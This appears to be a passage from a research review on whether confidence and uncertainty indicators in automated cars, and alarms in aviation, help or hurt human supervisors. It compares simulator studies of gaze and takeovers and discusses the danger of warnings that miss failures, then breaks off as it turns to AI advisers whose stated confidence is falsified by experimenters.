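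The timing of the glances is more informative. Gerber and colleagues also report viewing time while uncertainty was low or medium. Subtracting this from the total leaves about 46 seconds of viewing during high uncertainty for the group with bars and about 44 seconds for the group without. If people had looked up when the bars turned red, the group with bars should have had clearly less viewing time.

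Gerber and colleagues also mapped where each group was looking from moment to moment. The group with bars was slower to look at other road users and, near the end, noticeably late in reacting to a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road. This evidence is weaker, because one of the researchers identified the patterns by watching the maps repeatedly. The documentaries were also semi-transparent, so someone who seemed to be watching one could have been looking through it at the road.

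Two further groups had a more forceful indicator, which replaced the picture with a message to check the environment when uncertainty was high. These participants looked at the documentaries for only 376 seconds, or 355 if they also had the bars, and they looked less even while the picture was playing normally. Participants with the bars watched slightly more than those without them when the bars were the only indicator, and slightly less when the picture could also be interrupted, but neither difference was significant. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars alone were a mild prompt that people often ignored, but that they served as advance notice when an interruption was likely to follow.

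### Less watching with less trust

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Tove Helldin and colleagues, 2013) reported a similarly mixed result several years before the Toronto experiment. The researchers put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow, and gave some of them a continuous seven-bar display of the car's ability to cope. On average, the drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road ahead.

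Helldin and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because drivers could do more with their time without any loss of safety. That is a fair reading as long as the bars accurately show the car's ability, since drivers looked at the road less and still took over sooner. But these drivers had a display that helped them, so their faster takeovers are little evidence of how they would have managed if the bars had stayed high while the car's ability declined in the snow.

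In Toronto, the drivers with the request and bars watched the road less and trusted the automation more, so greater trust could explain why they looked away. Helldin's drivers also watched the road less, but Gerber and colleagues note that they trusted the automation less than the drivers without the display. Helldin and colleagues took the lower rating as a sign of better calibrated trust.

Trust in the car does not fully explain the results, because the drivers who trusted it less did not watch the road more. Trust in the display would explain both experiments. Drivers may doubt that a car can handle snow and still look away, because they expect the bars to drop before anything goes wrong. This attitude makes complacency toward the indicator possible, but it is an inference, since drivers rated the automation and not the display. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. The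 bars were in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, so drivers had to look away from the road to check them, and some of the extra time may have been spent reading the indicator.

### Evidence from people's own cars

The effect of an indicator is harder to see in ordinary driving because the automation itself changes where people look. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reviews earlier research in which drivers made longer glances away from the road when partial automation was on. In one of those studies, drivers also looked away more often when adaptive cruise control and lane centring were running together. So if the owner of a hands-free car looks at a phone for a long time, the cause could be the automated steering, the expectation of a warning, or both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar drivers in cars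 with the same automation but different indicators.

Surveys of owners show considerable misplaced confidence. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation in Cadillac, Nissan, Infiniti or Tesla vehicles. According to CBT News, about 40% of the Tesla Autopilot and Cadillac Super Cruise users said that the system had at some point switched off and refused to restart, which it does when a driver fails to pay attention. These drivers might have been waiting for the car to tell them when to look up, or they might equally have been ignoring it. The alerts before a lockout also concern the driver's attention, not the car's ability to cope, so they are not competence indicators, even if some owners treat them that way.

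A more recent survey suggests how owners could come to expect too much of a warning. In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) questioned 3,466 drivers recruited online. Fewer than one in six buyers said that the seller had explained what adaptive cruise control or lane centring needs to work, or when it might not work as expected. Buyers of new cars thought they understood the systems better than buyers of used cars did, but both groups did about equally well when tested, with a moderate and incomplete understanding. Most of those who had tried to learn about their cruise control did so by driving with it or reading the manual, and driving seldom reveals how often a warning fails to come. The survey shows that many owners lack this knowledge, but not that they look away because they expect a warning.

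Individual accidents can also mislead on this point. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) describes a crash involving Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. Shanahan told reporters that he had wrongly assumed the system was on when he bent down to pick up his phone, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. He had become used to having "zero worries" at low speed. He clearly trusted the automation, but nothing in his account suggests that he was counting on an alert. The system was off, and he should have been able to see that on the car's display.

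### Whether drivers watch less, and whether they watch on cue

The evidence that drivers with an indicator watch the road less therefore comes mainly from simulators. The Toronto and snow experiments both found this effect, with different displays and conditions, and in both, drivers with the indicator still responded better when they had to take over. This is reasonable support for the first of the four claims, but not for a general rule, since drivers in some other experiments watched the road more with an indicator.

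There is less support for the second claim, that the state of the indicator determines when people watch. The Toronto drivers with the request and bars did not act until an event had begun, and some who were ready to intervene waited until the request sounded. The request therefore influenced when they acted, but He and colleagues did not report whether it also determined when they looked. The viewing times from Gerber and colleagues come closest to testing that, and they count against the claim for silent bars. The bars were right next to the picture, and people who had them watched the documentaries about as much as people who did not.

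## Experiments in which an indicator brought attention back to the road

In other simulator experiments, drivers with an indicator turned back to the road as the automation neared its limits, and took over more safely than drivers without one. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) describes an early example. Participants did secondary tasks while supervising a car whose automation was sometimes highly reliable and sometimes much less so. Some also had a symbol that showed when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision (the time a car would take to hit an obstacle if both kept their current speed). They were also more aware of the traffic situation and better understood that the automation could fail.

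*Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins's (2019) master's thesis at the University of Toronto, describes the symbol as a cartoon face with a questioning look. It appeared three seconds before each uncertain situation and lengthened the minimum time to collision by an average of 1.1 seconds. In these situations, the vehicle ahead drove between two lanes (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Beyond mere take-over requests*). The symbol could prompt drivers to look, but no takeover request sounded, so they had to judge for themselves whether to step in.

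Drivers with the symbol also trusted the automation more. In the Toronto experiment by He and colleagues, higher trust was associated with less watching of the developing conflict. A rise in trust therefore does not show whether an indicator has made people better or worse supervisors.

### A heartbeat that quickened in fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tracked drivers' eye movements and takeovers. For 20 minutes, 34 participants did a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove along a British motorway at 70 mph. The indicator was an animated heartbeat behind the steering wheel, with a number beside it. It beat 50 times a minute when drivers could see for more than a kilometre and 140 times a minute when fog cut visibility to about 90 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

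At the end of the drive, a takeover request sounded seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was overtaking on the right. At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 metres in seven seconds, so the fog should still have hidden the stopped vehicle when the request sounded. Drivers who looked at the road beforehand could have noticed the fog and the overtaking vehicle, but not the stopped one.

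Kunze and colleagues compared two 40-second periods before the request, the first in clear conditions and the second in thick fog. When the fog came, drivers with the heartbeat increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by about 22 percentage points. In the same fog, drivers without it did not significantly change where they looked. Drivers with the heartbeat also trusted the automation less as visibility fell, while the other drivers' trust did not vary with the fog. Because the fog alone did not shift attention, the shift came from the display or from the display and the fog together.

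The takeovers were safer too. At the closest point, drivers with the heartbeat were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. They also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s² instead of 2.5. They did not start to respond significantly sooner, so they most likely already knew more about the traffic and chose a better manoeuvre. They also answered more questions about their surroundings correctly in a test partway through the drive, when the simulator froze and the screens went blank.

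However, drivers with the heartbeat display solved fewer search tasks, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest. They also reported putting in more effort, although their other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Before the request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display. In interviews, they said they particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would make this effort for long if the system kept driving safely. This is a serious concern, because an owner might go months without the kind of emergency that these participants met within 20 minutes.

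### Asking drivers to watch before asking them to take over

Lu and colleagues avoided the need for constant checking by using a monitoring request, an alert to watch the road but not necessarily take control. Their simulated car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while the driver played a game on a tablet. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, the driver heard a gong and a spoken request to monitor the road. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. Otherwise, the car kept driving itself and the driver could return to the game.

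Each participant also completed a drive with takeover requests alone. Lu and colleagues analysed the driving of 38 of the 41 participants and the eye movements of 34. When the takeover request sounded, drivers had their eyes on the road in 61 of 68 cases with the monitoring request, compared with 15 of 67 without it. With the monitoring request, they also braked 0.44 seconds sooner, and their minimum time to collision was 0.27 seconds longer. An extra 0.44 seconds of hard braking takes 13 km/h off the car's speed.

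There was no sign that the extra warning made drivers watch the road less the rest of the time. Between crossings, they looked at the road about 18% of the time with monitoring requests and 16% without them. They also did not overreact, braking only once in 114 approaches to an empty crossing. They reported a lower workload with the monitoring requests, and 31 of the 38 preferred that system.

This kind of monitoring request depends on a map and the car's position, so it would still sound in conditions that blind the car's cameras. However, it covers only places where designers expect trouble, such as crossings, junctions and roadworks. A driver approaching a broken-down lorry on an open motorway would get no request.

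### Interrupting the film

Gerber and colleagues showed drivers documentaries on a head-up display. For some drivers, they interrupted the picture but not the sound whenever uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. The table gives the average number of seconds each group looked at the picture area, with and without these interruptions and the uncertainty bars. The last row is the difference between the other two.

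| | Neither | Bars alone | Interruption alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drive | 473 | 512 | 376 | 355 |
| Low or medium uncertainty | 430 | 465 | 352 | 332 |
| High uncertainty | 44 | 46 | 25 | 23 |

Interruption alone cut film viewing by 97 seconds compared with having neither indicator, and 78 of those seconds came from periods when the picture was playing normally. The picture's disappearance therefore cannot explain most of the extra attention to the road. Gerber and colleagues saw drivers glance up at intervals after the picture returned, particularly on the motorway, where interruptions were rare. They call these glances "echoes" of the interruption.

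The interruptions seem to have caused viewers little trouble. The groups did not differ significantly in how usable they found the system or in how many questions about the documentaries they got wrong. The safety benefit is less certain. Participants had to press a button whenever they saw a particular sign that the researchers had added to the road scene, and the groups with interruptions did not spot significantly more of these signs or respond to them faster. This is a weak test of awareness, because Gerber and colleagues added the signs mainly to give people a reason to watch the road, but it suggests that people who look up more do not necessarily notice more. The drive also included no takeover, so the experiment did not test whether the interruptions would improve one.

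The bars alone produced no measurable improvement on these tests either. They appeared to help only in combination with the interruptions, when drivers seemed to look up sooner and were more likely to keep watching a hazard after the picture came back.

### Falling bars compared with a takeover request

In the Toronto thesis, Hopkins tested whether continuous information about reliability helps more than a single alert. The 36 participants supervised a simulated Level 2 car, and none had used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping before. Each participant drove with and without an indicator. For 19, the indicator was a takeover request that sounded six seconds before a failure. The other 17 saw seven bars, copied from the display that Helldin and colleagues used in the snow. The bars began to fall 26 seconds before a failure. At six seconds, they dropped below a marked threshold and turned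 orange, and the same beep sounded as in the takeover request.

In the predictable failures, the lane keeping followed the road's edge line into a turning lane at a junction instead of going straight, a weakness drivers had learned about in training. Other failures were unpredictable, with the car veering right on a straight road for no visible reason. The table shows how many drivers took over before the failure began.

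| | Without an indicator | With the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request, predictable failure | 5% | 37% |
| Takeover request, unpredictable failure | 0% | 41% |
| Reliability bars, predictable failure | 18% | 94% |
| Reliability bars, unpredictable failure | 0% | 82% |

The bars look far better, but Hopkins warns that the comparison is unfair. The bars gave 26 seconds' notice instead of six, and a failure followed every fall. A real display would often fall and recover without incident, so drivers would have less reason to act on it. The instructions also differed. Hopkins told drivers with the bars that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold.

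The timing suggests the beep still mattered a great deal. Drivers with the bars took over on average about three seconds before the failure, or three seconds after the beep, so most of them probably did not act on the falling bars alone. The bars may have prepared them to act decisively when the beep came, while drivers with only the request tended to put their hands on the wheel and wait. With either indicator, at least 94% of drivers had their hands on the wheel before the failure. Some may have thought this was enough, although they had to turn the wheel by five degrees to switch off the lane keeping.

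Hopkins counted how often drivers touched the secondary task in the 30 seconds before a failure, but did not report where they looked. Before unpredictable failures, the takeover request reduced these touches by 26% and the bars reduced them by 40%. The request was present for only the last six seconds, a fifth of the period. If drivers had carried on as usual until it sounded and then stopped completely, touches would have fallen by about 20%, which is within the confidence interval for the 26% reduction. The request may therefore have had no effect on attention until it sounded. The larger reduction with the bars suggests that some drivers put the task aside earlier, although the difference between the two indicators was not significant.

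Neither indicator significantly reduced use of the task before predictable failures. Even without an indicator, drivers touched it 36% less before these failures than before unpredictable ones, presumably because they could see the junction coming. An indicator seems to help most when drivers can't anticipate the failure from the road. Drivers are also least likely to catch these failures on their own if the indicator misses them.

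### A confidence value that slowed decisions

An indicator can hold drivers' attention and still delay their response. In *Can you rely on me?*, Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022) put 49 people in a simulated car whose automation could not predict with certainty what a pedestrian would do. The display showed the car's planned decision, and participants could enter their own decision to stop or drive through. They took longer to enter it when the display included a confidence value, and longest when that value was low. They also trusted the automation less and found the system less usable than when there was no confidence value.

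Low confidence may have made people examine the situation more carefully, which a designer would want if there were time. The delay alone does not show whether they decided better or worse. But at 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in a second, so a number that makes the driver think longer could use up the time needed to brake. A monitoring request avoids some of this problem because it comes several seconds before the driver has to decide.

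### Why the results differ

Drivers had another task both in these experiments and in some where they watched the road less. Hopkins used the same kind of phrase-matching task as He and colleagues, with the same bonus and in the same laboratory. The indicators differed in how they competed with the task. The bars of Gerber and colleagues changed silently beside an entertaining film, and people could easily ignore them. The heartbeat came with a red flash, the monitoring request with a gong and a spoken message, and Hopkins's bars with a beep.

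The timing of the warning matters more. An early warning gives drivers time to understand the traffic before they have to act, which may be why adding the traffic map restored the anticipation that drivers in He and colleagues' study lost with the request and bars alone. But drivers who expect plenty of notice have less reason to watch the road until it comes. Hopkins offers this as one explanation for why Helldin's drivers did more of their secondary task with an indicator while Beller's did less. Helldin's bars were always visible and could show a decline well in advance, whereas Beller's symbol gave only three seconds' notice. The automation also differed. According to Hopkins, Beller's drivers still had to steer, which would have kept them looking at the road.

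Differences in when the researchers measured attention also explain much of the conflict. He and colleagues looked at what drivers did as trouble developed, before the request sounded. Kunze and colleagues found that attention increased after the heartbeat had quickened, and Lu and colleagues found that it increased after the monitoring request. A driver who ignores the road until alerted and then looks up at once would anticipate almost nothing in He's experiment but respond very well in Lu's, so the same habit could produce both sets of results.

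The instructions may also have widened the gap, because those in He's experiment encouraged waiting and those Hopkins gave with the bars did not.

Researchers disagree less about takeovers than about gaze. In the experiments by He and by Helldin, drivers with the indicator kept longer gaps or took over sooner, even though they watched the road less. Beller, Kunze, Lu and Hopkins also found better takeovers with an indicator or an earlier warning. It is fairly well established, at least in simulators, that a correct, timely warning helps people respond. The effect on where they look beforehand varies with the design.

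Gaze is an ambiguous measure, because a driver who looks up from a phone may look at a display instead of the road. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) reports on 30 people observed on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself. When a takeover request came, they looked away from the road ahead and towards the instrument cluster. Kunze and colleagues counted glances at the heartbeat display as monitoring the driving, though they also measured time spent looking at the road separately. Hopkins describes a 2018 experiment by Kraft and colleagues in which drivers accepted a detailed status display more readily than a simple one, but spent more time watching the detailed display than the road.

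*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with partial automation in which an interface that showed the automation's limits through more than one sense led to more appropriate attention than a basic visual display, though the effect depended on the driving context. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) recommends structured takeover requests in several stages, adapted to how individual drivers respond. This advice applies to scheduled takeovers, such as leaving a motorway at a known exit, which are the easiest cases for an indicator because the car has the information in advance.

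### Attention that follows the indicator

Drivers who look up when the indicator reports trouble, and relax when it does not, are using it as its designers intended. When the indicator is right, this habit brings their attention to the road when it is most needed and frees them to do something else the rest of the time. But the same habit keeps their eyes off the road when the indicator misses a problem. An experiment in which the indicator is always right can therefore count the habit as a success without revealing the harm it would cause after a miss.

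If the heartbeat in Kunze's study had stayed at a reassuring 50 while fog cut visibility to 90 metres, there is little reason to think drivers would have watched the road more, since drivers without the display did not. They would have lost the benefit of the display, but it is less clear that they would have done worse than drivers who never had it. Even when the heartbeat was slow, drivers with the display checked the driving more often than those without it, although some of those checks were of the heartbeat itself. Drivers who pay more attention when an indicator signals danger do not necessarily pay less than normal when it is silent, and an indicator's failure to warn would be more dangerous than having no indicator only if they did.

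Lu and colleagues tested a partial failure of this kind in a final drive. The monitoring request worked as before, but no takeover request followed when pedestrians stepped onto the last crossing. Three of the 38 drivers hit them. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said in interviews afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. Nobody had hit a pedestrian in the 76 crossings where both requests worked.

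The other 35 drivers braked, but later and harder than when they last received both requests. They started to brake 2.4 seconds after the pedestrians came into view, compared with 1.8 seconds before, and their minimum time to collision fell from 2.9 seconds to 2.0. This drive always came last, so practice should have made them react faster.

The design encouraged drivers to expect the second alert, since every previous pedestrian had come with one. Lu and colleagues had told participants that the system would issue a takeover request if it detected a critical event, but not that it would fail to detect one on this drive. Three collisions are also too few to estimate the collision rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 21% of drivers. Still, the monitoring request had brought these drivers' eyes back to the road, and some of them went on waiting for an alert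 while the pedestrians were in plain view.

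## What supervisors do when no warning comes

The last of the four claims is that supervisors with an indicator catch fewer of the failures it misses than they would without one. Alarm experiments give this some support, particularly for busy people. The evidence from driving is indirect, because most experiments with silent failures gave nobody an indicator, and most experiments with indicators used ones that always worked.

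### The experiment that would settle it

Suppose two groups of drivers supervise the same automation. One group has an indicator, which they have come to trust after several correct warnings, and the other has never had an indicator. The automation then fails in the same way for both groups while the indicator reads normal. If the claim is right, a smaller share of the drivers with the indicator will step in on time.

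The experiment needs a failure that unaided drivers sometimes catch. Nobody without an indicator took over before Hopkins's unpredictable failures began, so a missed warning could not have made that result worse. Both groups also need to go through the same earlier failures. Drivers without an indicator will get no warning of these and may become more watchful, but the experiment should measure that effect too, since people learn about failures the same way on the road.

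Such an experiment needs many participants. As Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, each person can be truly surprised only once. Each driver therefore provides only one yes-or-no result. If 80% of drivers without an indicator and 60% of drivers with one would catch the failure, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The Toronto experiment had 16 people for each display.

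None of the experiments with graded displays by He, Helldin, Gerber, Kunze or Hopkins made this comparison. The takeover request in He's experiment always sounded when it should have, and the bars on Hopkins's display fell before every failure. Lu and colleagues withheld a takeover request once, but all their drivers were used to getting one. *How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* describes a similar gap in research on trust, where little is known about the effect of a car giving unreliable information about its own status.

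### Notifications that often came to nothing

One driving experiment varied how well a confidence warning matched the automation's failures. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) put 34 volunteers in a simulator whose cabin moved with the car. The notification meant that the system was performing below its best but well enough to stay on, and that drivers should be especially vigilant. It did not require them to take control. A separate takeover request was used for that.

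The 32-minute drive included 16 stretches, one every two minutes, where the car might drift out of its lane. For some drivers, a real failure followed every notification, while for others no failure followed many of them. Tijerina and colleagues also varied whether the car drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder, and whether drivers could see why it was drifting.

Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when many notifications were not followed by a drift and the cause was not visible. Some drivers in this situation also responded later. The pattern was the same whether the car was heading for traffic or for the shoulder. Delayed responses were less common when the notifications matched the failures perfectly. Yet drivers in every condition judged the notifications useful and acceptable, so their approval did not reliably show how well the warnings worked.

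Tijerina and colleagues discuss these results as a "cry wolf" effect. The unneeded notifications were false alarms, so the experiment mainly concerns compliance, and drivers who stop taking warnings seriously are not trusting the indicator too much. The experiment also varied only the quality of the notifications, not whether drivers had them, and it had about four people in each of its eight combinations of conditions. It is still relevant to misses, because a designer can reduce them by issuing notifications more readily, and these results suggest that drivers may then respond less promptly.

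### Alarms that miss some failures

Alarm researchers have come closer to the decisive comparison because they often include a group with no alarm. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) asked 39 student pilots to fly a simulated drone, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for the gauges, another had a perfect alarm, and a third had an alarm that missed three of the ten failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

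All the groups caught every failure when they were not busy. The table shows how they did when a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target, and how much of their looking time they spent on the gauges in quieter periods.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm that missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught when busy | 92% | 100% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 14.8 s |
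| Looking time on gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 18.6% |

The 58% covers both the failures the alarm flagged and those it missed. But when the alarm sounded, these pilots looked at the gauges within about four seconds, as quickly as the pilots with the perfect alarm, so most of the failures they overlooked were probably ones the alarm had missed. If so, busy pilots caught far fewer of those than pilots who had never had an alarm, as the claim predicts. The groups were small, though, and Wickens and colleagues do not report a direct test of this difference.

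These pilots did not trust their alarm blindly, since in quiet periods they watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm. They may have gone back to relying on it only when they had no attention to spare. Palmer and colleagues found that airline crews gave up redundant checks under the same condition. The pilots with the perfect alarm are more like drivers with a trusted indicator, and they looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without an alarm. But their alarm never missed, so nobody knows how they would have responded to a miss.

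People can compensate for misses when they know to expect them. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which 32 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. For one group, the alarm flagged only 8 of 40 failures. This group still caught 95% of the failures it missed, and their average response time over all failures was 0.88 seconds, compared with 0.82 for people with no alarm. But in doing so, they tracked the target less accurately than people with a perfect alarm, and they wrongly reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong, compared with 7%.

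The alarm missed four failures in five, so participants had little reason to trust it. The screen also flashed green or red after each 30-second trial to show whether they had been right, so they learned of every miss immediately, whereas drivers get no such feedback. Dixon and colleagues show that people do not become complacent when an alarm is silent if they know the silence means very little. This leaves open whether they become complacent when they have good reason to trust the silence.

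Onnasch and colleagues tested more reliable alarms by giving 65 engineering students a simulated flight with three tasks, including spotting faults on four engine gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. Thirteen students had no alarm, and four groups of thirteen had alarms that flagged between 69% and 94% of the faults. The students with alarms knew that their alarm was imperfect but not how often it missed faults, and they got no feedback when they overlooked one.

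The published detection rates combine flagged and unflagged faults, so any estimate of how many unflagged faults people caught depends on how many flagged ones they are assumed to have dealt with. The last two columns show the estimate under two such assumptions.

| Faults flagged by the alarm | All faults caught | Unflagged faults caught, if people dealt with all flagged ones | Unflagged faults caught, if they dealt with 98% of flagged ones |
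|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 69% | 91% | 70% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| 88% | 93% | 46% | 60% |
| 94% | 96% | 33% | 63% |

People with the two less reliable alarms seem to have caught unflagged faults about as often as people with no alarm, but those with the two more reliable alarms may have caught them considerably less often. The estimate for the most reliable alarm is fragile because the people using it faced only 39 unflagged faults and 585 flagged ones. They missed 26 faults. If all 26 were unflagged, they caught a third of the unflagged faults, but if 12 of the 26 were flagged, they caught almost two thirds.

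Their eye movements fit the same pattern. The groups with the two most reliable alarms spent the least time looking at the gauges, while the group with the least reliable alarm came to watch them about as much as people with no alarm. Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain why the first two groups looked less, since both underestimated how reliable their alarms were. After the second of the three blocks, students with the best alarm estimated its reliability at 87% when it was 94%, and those with the next best estimated 80% when it was 88%.

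All four alarms also reduced the total number of overlooked faults, even though people caught fewer of the faults the alarms did not flag. Wickens and Dixon's review of 22 studies, which Onnasch and colleagues summarise, found that people and their automation did better together as the automation became more reliable. Below about 70% reliability, they did worse than people with no automation.

### The first failure

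People often respond especially badly when automation fails for the first time after a long period of good service, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Averaging over many misses hides this effect, because only the first miss can come as a complete surprise. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the alarm missed 32 failures, so anyone surprised by the first had 31 more chances to do better. A driver whose indicator misses one failure every seven years might never get used to misses, and would react to nearly every one as if it were the first.

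Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues measured how drivers responded to a first and a second silent failure. In a simulator in Gothenburg, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h on two drives of about 25 minutes each. On the first drive, they used plain cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. On the second, they used adaptive cruise control, which was meant to slow the car when the van braked. The van braked six times on each drive. The third and sixth times it braked on the second drive, the adaptive system did nothing and gave no warning.

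Drivers braked later for a van when adaptive cruise control failed than they did on the same occasions with plain cruise control. They also responded more slowly to the first failure than to the second. With plain cruise control, their response times did not differ significantly between the two occasions, so practice at braking for the van probably doesn't explain the improvement. More likely, the first failure taught them that the system could fail.

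The delay may come from what drivers expect to see. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues model the decision to brake as evidence *A* that builds up until it reaches 1:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*ε − *m* + noise.

Here ε is the difference between how fast the van seems to loom and how fast the driver expected it to loom. The gain *k* sets how much that difference counts, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking. With plain cruise control, the driver expects no looming, so ε grows as soon as the van slows. With adaptive cruise control, the driver expects some looming even when the system is braking properly. The evidence therefore builds more slowly, and the driver brakes later despite watching the van the whole time.

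Supervising the system might instead make drivers less alert, which would lower *k*. In the fitted model, *k* falls from 4.8 to 1.6. This version matched the spread of response times better, but the researchers had to refit *k* for the adaptive drive, whereas the model based on expectation predicted the average delay without refitting. The drivers' own accounts also support the expectation explanation. When asked what had first alerted them to a failure, 27 of the 49 said that the car had not braked or otherwise handled the situation as they expected. Nine had not noticed a failure.

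When a van ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s², the fitted model with reduced alertness, run without noise, predicts that the driver will brake after about 2.8 seconds with plain cruise control and about 4.5 seconds when the adaptive system fails. If the van came to a complete stop, the driver using plain cruise control could avoid it by braking at a little under 4 m/s². The driver whose adaptive system failed would need about 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

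The real delay may be longer, because drivers could have learned when to expect the van to brake. They always drove with plain cruise control first, so they had seen the van brake six times before they tried the adaptive system, and the van braked only where the road narrowed to one lane. Neither drive included a confidence indicator, so the experiment measures the effect of trusting the automation itself. Drivers who trusted an indicator might expect a warning as well as automatic braking, which would give them another reason to wait, but how much longer is unknown.

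Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that drivers' response times to failures of automated steering depended on how severe the failure was and how much mental work they were doing. Almost anyone would notice a violent swerve, so an experiment that used one might find no difference between drivers with and without an indicator. A slow drift would be a better test, because people who look up often should notice it sooner.

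### Seeing the hazard without reacting

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. Volvo Cars studied this on a Swedish test track with 106 of its employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. The employees supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another vehicle for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the supervised car would reach the object.

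In the first of three experiments, the car braked by itself and nothing reminded drivers to watch the road. More than a third of the 30 drivers looked away for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. In the second and third experiments, the car reminded drivers to pay attention but did not brake for the object. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for as long as eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers in these two experiments hit the object even though they had been looking towards it.

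Sixty of the 76 drivers had been trained and knew that the car might not detect objects in the road. Thirty of these 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them crashed, seven of them while holding the wheel. Of the 30 who got no reminders, seven crashed. Drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. They rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

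Seeing the car fail at one thing apparently did not lead drivers in the second experiment to expect it to fail at another. The car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag, about the same rate as in the third experiment, where there had been no drift.

The track had no other traffic and the objects were harmless, so some drivers may have been more willing to wait and see than they would be on a road. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The reminders also concerned the driver's attention, not the car's ability to cope, so these drivers were trusting the automation rather than a competence indicator.

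An indicator could make the same mistake more tempting, because its silence is evidence that the car can cope. Suppose a driver sees a stopped vehicle and thinks there is an even chance that the car will not brake for it. If the indicator misses 5% of failures and gives almost no false alarms, its silence lowers that chance to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5%.

Waiting then seems sensible. But if the indicator misses 80% of the failures that involve stopped vehicles, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of a failure only to 44%, and the driver should brake. A driver who knows only the overall miss rate can't tell these cases apart, and has a few seconds at most to think. Something like this may have happened to the three drivers in Lu and colleagues' experiment who hit pedestrians they were looking at while relying on a takeover request.

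Eye tracking alone therefore cannot show whether an indicator makes silent failures more dangerous. Drivers with and without an indicator might look at a hazard equally soon, but those with one might take longer to decide that the car would not handle it.

### From alarms to graded displays

The alarms in these experiments were either silent or sounding, whereas a confidence bar or percentage has many levels. The results probably carry over anyway, because both kinds of indicator let people turn to something else while all seems well, and a bar that stays high through a failure gives no more warning than a silent alarm. The bar might even be more reassuring, since silence could mean that the alarm is broken, while a high bar looks like evidence that the system is working.

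People may also treat a graded display as if it had only two states. Most of Hopkins's drivers saw the bars fall for 20 seconds but did not take over until after the beep. If drivers generally ignore the bar until it falls to a level they have chosen, they are using it as an alarm, and the alarm results should apply fairly directly.

On the other hand, a graded display can be partly right. If the bar drops from seven segments to five before a failure, an attentive driver might look up, whereas a two-state alarm with its threshold at three would not sound. The bar's movement also reminds people that the automation's ability varies. Drivers in Helldin's study trusted their car less when they had the bars, and that doubt might help them react if the bars were wrong. Drivers who look at the road can also compare it with the bar, and a full bar in thick fog should make them suspicious.

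These advantages depend on the driver looking at the display or the road. Drivers who ignore silent bars, as Gerber's participants seem to have done, would probably miss a small drop, so a graded display without a sound would protect them less than an ordinary alarm. The alarm results therefore seem to apply best when the display stays high throughout a failure, or when the driver is too absorbed in something else to see it fall. They apply less to drivers who check the display regularly and would notice a partial drop.

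## Whether people notice that an AI system's stated confidence is wrong

None of the driving experiments with graded displays tested whether drivers would notice a bar that was wrong. Researchers have run that kind of test with AI advisers, which suggest an answer, often with a percentage for how likely it is to be right, and leave the decision to a person. An experimenter can falsify the percentage without putting anyone in danger.

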